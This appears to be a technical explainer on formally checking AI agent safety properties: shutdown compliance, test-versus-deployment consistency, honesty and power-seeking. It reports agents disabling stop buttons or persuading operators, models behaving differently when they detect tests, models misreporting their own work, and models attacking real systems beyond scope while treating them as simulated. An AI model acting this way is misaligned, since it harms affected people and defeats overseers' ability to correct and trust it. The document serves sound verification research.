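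A PCTL checker evaluates the innermost part of a formula first. Here it computes the probability of halting within five steps from each state, then searches the graph for a reachable *asked* state where this probability is below 0.99. An agent that notices a stop request with probability 0.6 at each step halts within five steps with probability 0.9898, so it fails. With a limit of six steps, the probability would be 0.9959 and the agent would pass.

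Certifying the property requires knowing when people can make requests, but not how often they do. If the agent ignores requests during file transfers, the formula fails even if the chance of a request during a transfer is one in a million. The property is therefore hard to test by sampling, because a tester may never see the one state in which the agent doesn't respond.

An agent can also satisfy the formula by ensuring that nobody ever asks. If it disables the stop button, *asked* is never true and the implication always holds. Adding P≥1 [G (running → button_works)] rules this out. Ruling out an agent that talks its operator out of pressing the button is harder, because the model then has to include the operator. One would want to know whether the operator would have pressed the button without the agent's messages, and PCTL can't express that comparison.

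### The same behaviour in tests and in deployment

PCTL compares probabilities with fixed numbers, not with each other. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, extend it so that a formula can refer to several starting states at once:

∀s ∀s′: test(s) ∧ deployed(s′) → P(F harm from s) = P(F harm from s′).

A *probabilistic hyperproperty* is a requirement that relates separate runs. For example, it can require the probability of harm to be the same from every starting state in a test and every starting state in deployment. The logic used to state these requirements also allows subtraction, so one can instead require the probabilities to differ by at most 0.01.

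Hyperproperties come from computer security, where *noninterference* means that a secret input has no effect on what outsiders can observe. Here the secret is whether the system is being tested, and the observable output is the system's actions. The system may detect that it is being tested, as long as this doesn't change its actions. For a Markov chain, checking a HyperPCTL formula takes time polynomial in the size of the chain, although the time can grow steeply with the length of the formula.

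If users or attackers choose some of the inputs, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), and checking HyperPCTL properties becomes undecidable. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) restores decidability by considering only strategies that use neither memory nor randomness, and *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports the same for a related logic called PHL. This restriction leaves out many attackers. Even one who tosses a coin once and remembers the result can produce probabilities that no memoryless strategy can.

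*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) restricts the formula instead of the chooser. It allows only comparisons between probabilities of events, such as reaching a state, and its algorithm can often check these in polynomial time against choosers with unlimited memory. To compare two events, the algorithm assigns a reward of 1 to one and −1 to the other, then computes the lowest and highest expected total reward. If both are between −ε and ε, no chooser can make the two probabilities differ by more than ε.

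This doesn't fully solve the testing problem. A chooser who sees the starting state can act differently in tests and in deployment, so the check compares a careful user in one with a reckless user in the other. Any agent whose risk depends strongly on its user will fail the check. Requiring the same user behaviour in both settings means hiding the setting from the user, which reintroduces the difficulties of hidden states.

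### The distance between two chains

A certifier may want to compare everything an agent visibly does, not just one kind of harm. A *labelled Markov chain* outputs a letter at each step, and the letters can stand for the agent's actions. The chain eventually stops, so it assigns a probability to every finite word.

An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two such chains give every word the same probability. Put the two chains side by side as one chain with n states, and let π₁ and π₂ be the two starting distributions. For a word w, the difference between the two probabilities is

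(π₁ − π₂) · M(w) · η,

where M(w) is the product of the transition matrices for the letters of w, and η lists each state's probability of stopping. The vectors M(w)·η have n entries, so at most n of them are linearly independent. The algorithm starts with η, multiplies by the matrix of each letter in turn, and keeps a result only if it isn't a combination of vectors already kept. It finishes after keeping at most n vectors. If π₁ − π₂ gives zero on all of them, it gives zero on every word.

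If the chains differ, the *total variation distance* measures by how much. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two chains give to any set of words W:

d = max |π₁(W) − π₂(W)| = ½ · Σ |π₁(w) − π₂(w)|.

The sum runs over all words w. A certifier can use the distance d to bound risk in deployment, because an event with probability r in tests has probability at most r + d in deployment. A tested risk of 0.001 and a distance of 0.05 therefore guarantee only that the deployment risk is at most 0.051, and a bound of one in a million requires a distance below one in a million.

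Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, and Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, settle most of the questions about computing it:

| Question about the distance | How hard it is |
|---|---|
| Is it 0? | polynomial time |
| Is it 1, so that an observer can almost always tell the chains apart? | polynomial time |
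| What is it, to within a chosen error? | #P-hard, but possible with polynomial memory |
| Is it strictly above a threshold? | undecidable |
| Is it at least a threshold? | left open by Kiefer |
| Is it above a threshold, for chains without loops? | PP-complete |

#P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a problem in NP. PP contains questions about whether more than half of all candidates are solutions. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the hardest problems of either kind.

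Kiefer proves undecidability by turning a probabilistic automaton A into two chains. Both generate the same random words and then add a final mark. After a word w, the first chain adds "+" or "0" with equal probability. The second runs A on w and adds "+" if A accepts, which happens with probability A(w), and "−" if it doesn't. If no word has A(w) above 1/2, the distance between the chains equals the probability that the second chain ends with "−", which is easy to compute. If some word does, the distance is larger. Deciding whether the distance exceeds that probability would therefore solve the emptiness problem.

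A certifier can avoid this difficulty by accepting a small error. Both chains eventually stop, so nearly all their probability lies on words up to some length, and a program can add up the differences between the two chains' probabilities for those words. This doesn't work for the gap problem for automata, because the word is chosen rather than generated at random, and a very long word counts as much as a short one.

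Sampling can also estimate the total variation distance between a language model's outputs under two fixed prompts. A tester draws texts w from the first prompt, uses the software to compute each text's probability under both prompts, π₁(w) and π₂(w), and averages max(0, 1 − π₂(w)/π₁(w)). The expected value of this average is exactly the distance. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality 18,445 texts give the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. For long texts the distance will often be close to 1, because small differences in wording accumulate. Comparing a few labels, such as whether the model caused harm, is usually more informative.

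### Evidence that models behave differently in tests

A model can behave very differently when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it took the shortcut in 7% of runs. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs without that sentence and 53% with it.

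If an observer records only whether the model took the shortcut, the distance between the two settings is 0.27 for Fable 5.2 and 0.04 for Fable 5.1. Over ten independent runs, the distance for Fable 5.2 rises to 0.75. The experiment covers one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings "very tentative".

Anthropic looked in the internal activity of its networks for signs that awareness of a test was affecting a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

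These percentages don't measure the distance between a model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in deployment. A model could suspect a test every time and still act as it would in deployment, which cheema calls *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic's figures suggest that awareness affects choices, but cheema points out that the company gives little indication of how much behaviour changes or in which direction. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains that the direction matters because a model might appear safe, or hide an ability, to improve its chances of deployment or to avoid being retrained.

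The algorithms for comparing chains need one chain for the model's behaviour in tests and another for its behaviour in real use. Before release, a tester has only the first, because any run the tester sets up is a test. Running the model with and without a sentence about benchmarks compares two kinds of test, and the model may recognise both as tests. After release, a developer can compare test results with records of real use, but any harm in those records has already happened.

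### When a test reaches the real world

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Willison's *30th July 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

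In the testers' model of these exercises, no transition led out of the simulation. The formula P≤0 [F outside_system] therefore holds in that model for every policy, and a model checker could prove it with a simple graph search. The proof would have been correct, but the intrusions would still have happened because the real system had a transition that the model lacked.

Even counting the violations afterwards was difficult. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. It had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

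A separate incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release. Its testers had deliberately switched on internet access but hadn't anticipated how the model would use it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

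These cases also show that a model may behave worse in a test than in deployment if it assumes that its actions in the test have no real consequences. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

### Honesty

A formula for honesty is easy to write:

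P≤0.01 [F≤200 (asserts ∧ ¬believes)].

Suppose we require that the probability that the system asserts something it doesn't believe within 200 steps be at most 0.01. This requirement has the form of a bounded reachability property, and it would be as easy to check as the list of harmful actions if every state had the labels *asserts* and *believes*. A program that reads the output can supply the first label, but nothing in the model supplies the second.

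When a language model writes text, the state of the Markov chain is the text so far, which doesn't record what the model takes to be true. The state can be extended to include the model's internal activity, but reading beliefs from that activity still requires a rule. Researchers can train a second program to guess the beliefs, but a certificate would then show only that the model's statements agree with those guesses.

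The investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues shows that a certifier could reach opposite verdicts on the same behaviour depending on how the label *believes* is defined. They replayed the AISI incident in simulation. While working, Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. When asked directly about some of these situations, it answered that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in them anyway. The model believed its targets were simulated if its reasoning defines its beliefs, but believed they were real if its answers do.

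Some narrower properties can use labels from outside the model:

- **True statements.** In a warehouse database, a program can look up whether a claim about the stock is true. The formula P≤0.01 [F≤200 (asserts ∧ ¬true)] counts an innocent mistake as a violation and misses a lie that happens to be true.
- **Admitting to being an AI.** UK AISI released a benchmark called RealityTest in June 2026 that examines whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked. The tester knows the right answer, so the formula can have the same form as the one for stop requests.
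- **Accurate reports of one's own work.** peralice found that Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which materially changed what the solution did. In such cases a program can compare the report with the code.

A system could pass all three checks and still mislead people, either about something nobody had labelled or by choosing which true things to mention.

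### Not gathering power

An agent with almost any goal can benefit from money, access and staying switched on. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, warns that a model that seemed cooperative in tests could accumulate credentials or resist shutdown once deployed. Measuring whether an action increases an agent's power requires considering how well the agent could then achieve many different goals, not just its own.

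The best-known definition is from Alexander Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They draw a reward function R at random from a chosen distribution, compute V(s), the best achievable total of discounted rewards from state s, and average over all R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · mean of (V(s) − R(s)).

Here γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction rescales the total to the size of a one-step reward. The paper proves that in MDPs with certain symmetries, the optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep more options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The theorem is about optimal policies, and a trained network may be far from optimal.

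Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv (2005) introduced an older measure, *empowerment*, which is the maximum amount of information an agent's actions can transmit to its later sensor readings. It requires no distribution over goals, but it measures the agent's influence over its own observations, which may have little to do with its influence over people.

In a small finite MDP, a program can estimate POWER by solving the MDP for a sample of goals, which takes polynomial time per goal. It can then label every state whose POWER is above some threshold as *powerful* and check P≤0.01 [F≤200 powerful]. This is an ordinary reachability property again, but the result depends on the choice of goals.

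Suppose there are ten possible results that an agent might want, three of which it can achieve inside its sandbox. With stolen credentials it can achieve nine, including those three. As a simplified measure, take the probability that a randomly drawn goal is achievable:

| State | All ten results equally likely | 80% of goals are for the three sandbox results |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |
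| Working in the sandbox | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Holding stolen credentials | 0.9 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the measure flags only the theft under the first distribution, but also flags normal work under the second. We can't determine mathematically which distribution is right. For a narrow agent, it may be simpler to put "obtains credentials that the task doesn't need" on the list of harmful actions. The measure is more useful for finding routes to power that nobody has thought to list, but a program can find them only if the world model contains them.

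Power can also accumulate across many copies of one system. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (Tsai, Phalakarn and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of reading the same model. If the probabilities describe one agent's random moves, checking whether the agent is likely to reach a given state takes polynomial time. If they describe the shares of a large population that move each way, checking whether the population ever reaches a given distribution is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, even when the model involves no choices. A limit on the probability that one copy ever obtains administrator access is therefore much easier to check than a limit on the share of copies that have it at the same time. If the number of steps is limited, a program can compute the shares at each step.

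### Good behaviour on every input

The requirements so far concern a fixed policy with fixed or random inputs. Alignment research often asks for more, namely good behaviour whatever anyone types:

for every input w, A(w) ≤ 0.01.

Let A(w) be the probability of harm on input w. If the system is a finite probabilistic automaton and w can have any length, deciding whether A(w) stays within a given bound for every w is the emptiness problem. This problem is undecidable, and the gap theorem shows that allowing a margin of error doesn't make it decidable. Deciding whether the system behaves well with at least a given probability on every input is the universality problem, which Fijalkow shows is also undecidable.

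A filter can instead block the dangerous inputs if the threshold is *isolated*, meaning that no word's probability lies within some fixed distance of it. Rabin proved in 1963 that an ordinary finite automaton can then recognise exactly the words at or above the threshold. But no algorithm can decide for every probabilistic automaton whether a threshold is isolated.

How much this matters depends on what the person choosing the inputs can see. Someone chatting with a language model reads each reply before writing the next message. If the system's state is just the visible conversation, the user sees the state, and the model is an MDP. With a limit on conversation length, the worst case is decidable, although there are far too many possible conversations to check. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page writes them in advance and may never see how the agent responds, which is closer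 to the blind choice in the undecidability theorem.

### Do the checkable properties cover what matters?

Existing methods are best suited to checking limits on actions: no listed harm, prompt shutdown and no unauthorised access. These are arguably the right priorities. A cap on an agent's transfers protects a bank against large losses whether the agent is honest, mistaken or deceptive. Reliable shutdown lets people correct unforeseen problems. In the test-or-deployment example, the ceiling on harm held for every policy, including those that deceive their testers.

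The opposing view is that these limits leave out what makes alignment hard. They cover listed actions and modelled transitions, while the greatest worry is a capable system that finds an unlisted route. Outside the model, safety depends on how the system judges the situation, which has more to do with honesty and motives than with reachability. Limits also need monitors to enforce them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

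The four intrusions Anthropic disclosed support both positions. A working block on outgoing connections would have prevented all of them, whatever the models believed. But the testers thought there was no connection, and once that assumption failed, the outcome depended on the models' judgement. Limits on actions therefore seem worth proving first, along with regular tests of the real boundary, but a system that might get past that boundary still needs the other properties.

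The table shows how far each class of methods can go with each property:

| Property | Exact check of a finite model | Restricted automata and POMDPs | Certificates for continuous states | Text up to a length limit | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No listed harmful action | yes | upper bound for all policies | upper bound | lower and upper bounds | yes, with a stated error |
| Stopping when asked | yes | upper bound on missed deadlines | yes, if a missed deadline is a bad state | bounds for given requests | only for requests that occur in the sample |
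| Same behaviour in tests and deployment | yes, given both chains | bounds the harm, not the difference | from bounds on each risk | yes, for two given prompts | yes, given runs from both settings |
| Honesty | needs a belief label | needs a belief label | needs a belief label | needs a belief label | needs a belief label |
| Not gathering power | yes, for chosen goals | approximately, for chosen goals | only for listed gains | only for listed gains | only for listed gains |
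| Good behaviour on every input | yes, if the chooser sees the state | yes, up to a gap, with limited ambiguity | if the certificate covers every input | only for small sets of inputs | no, only on average |
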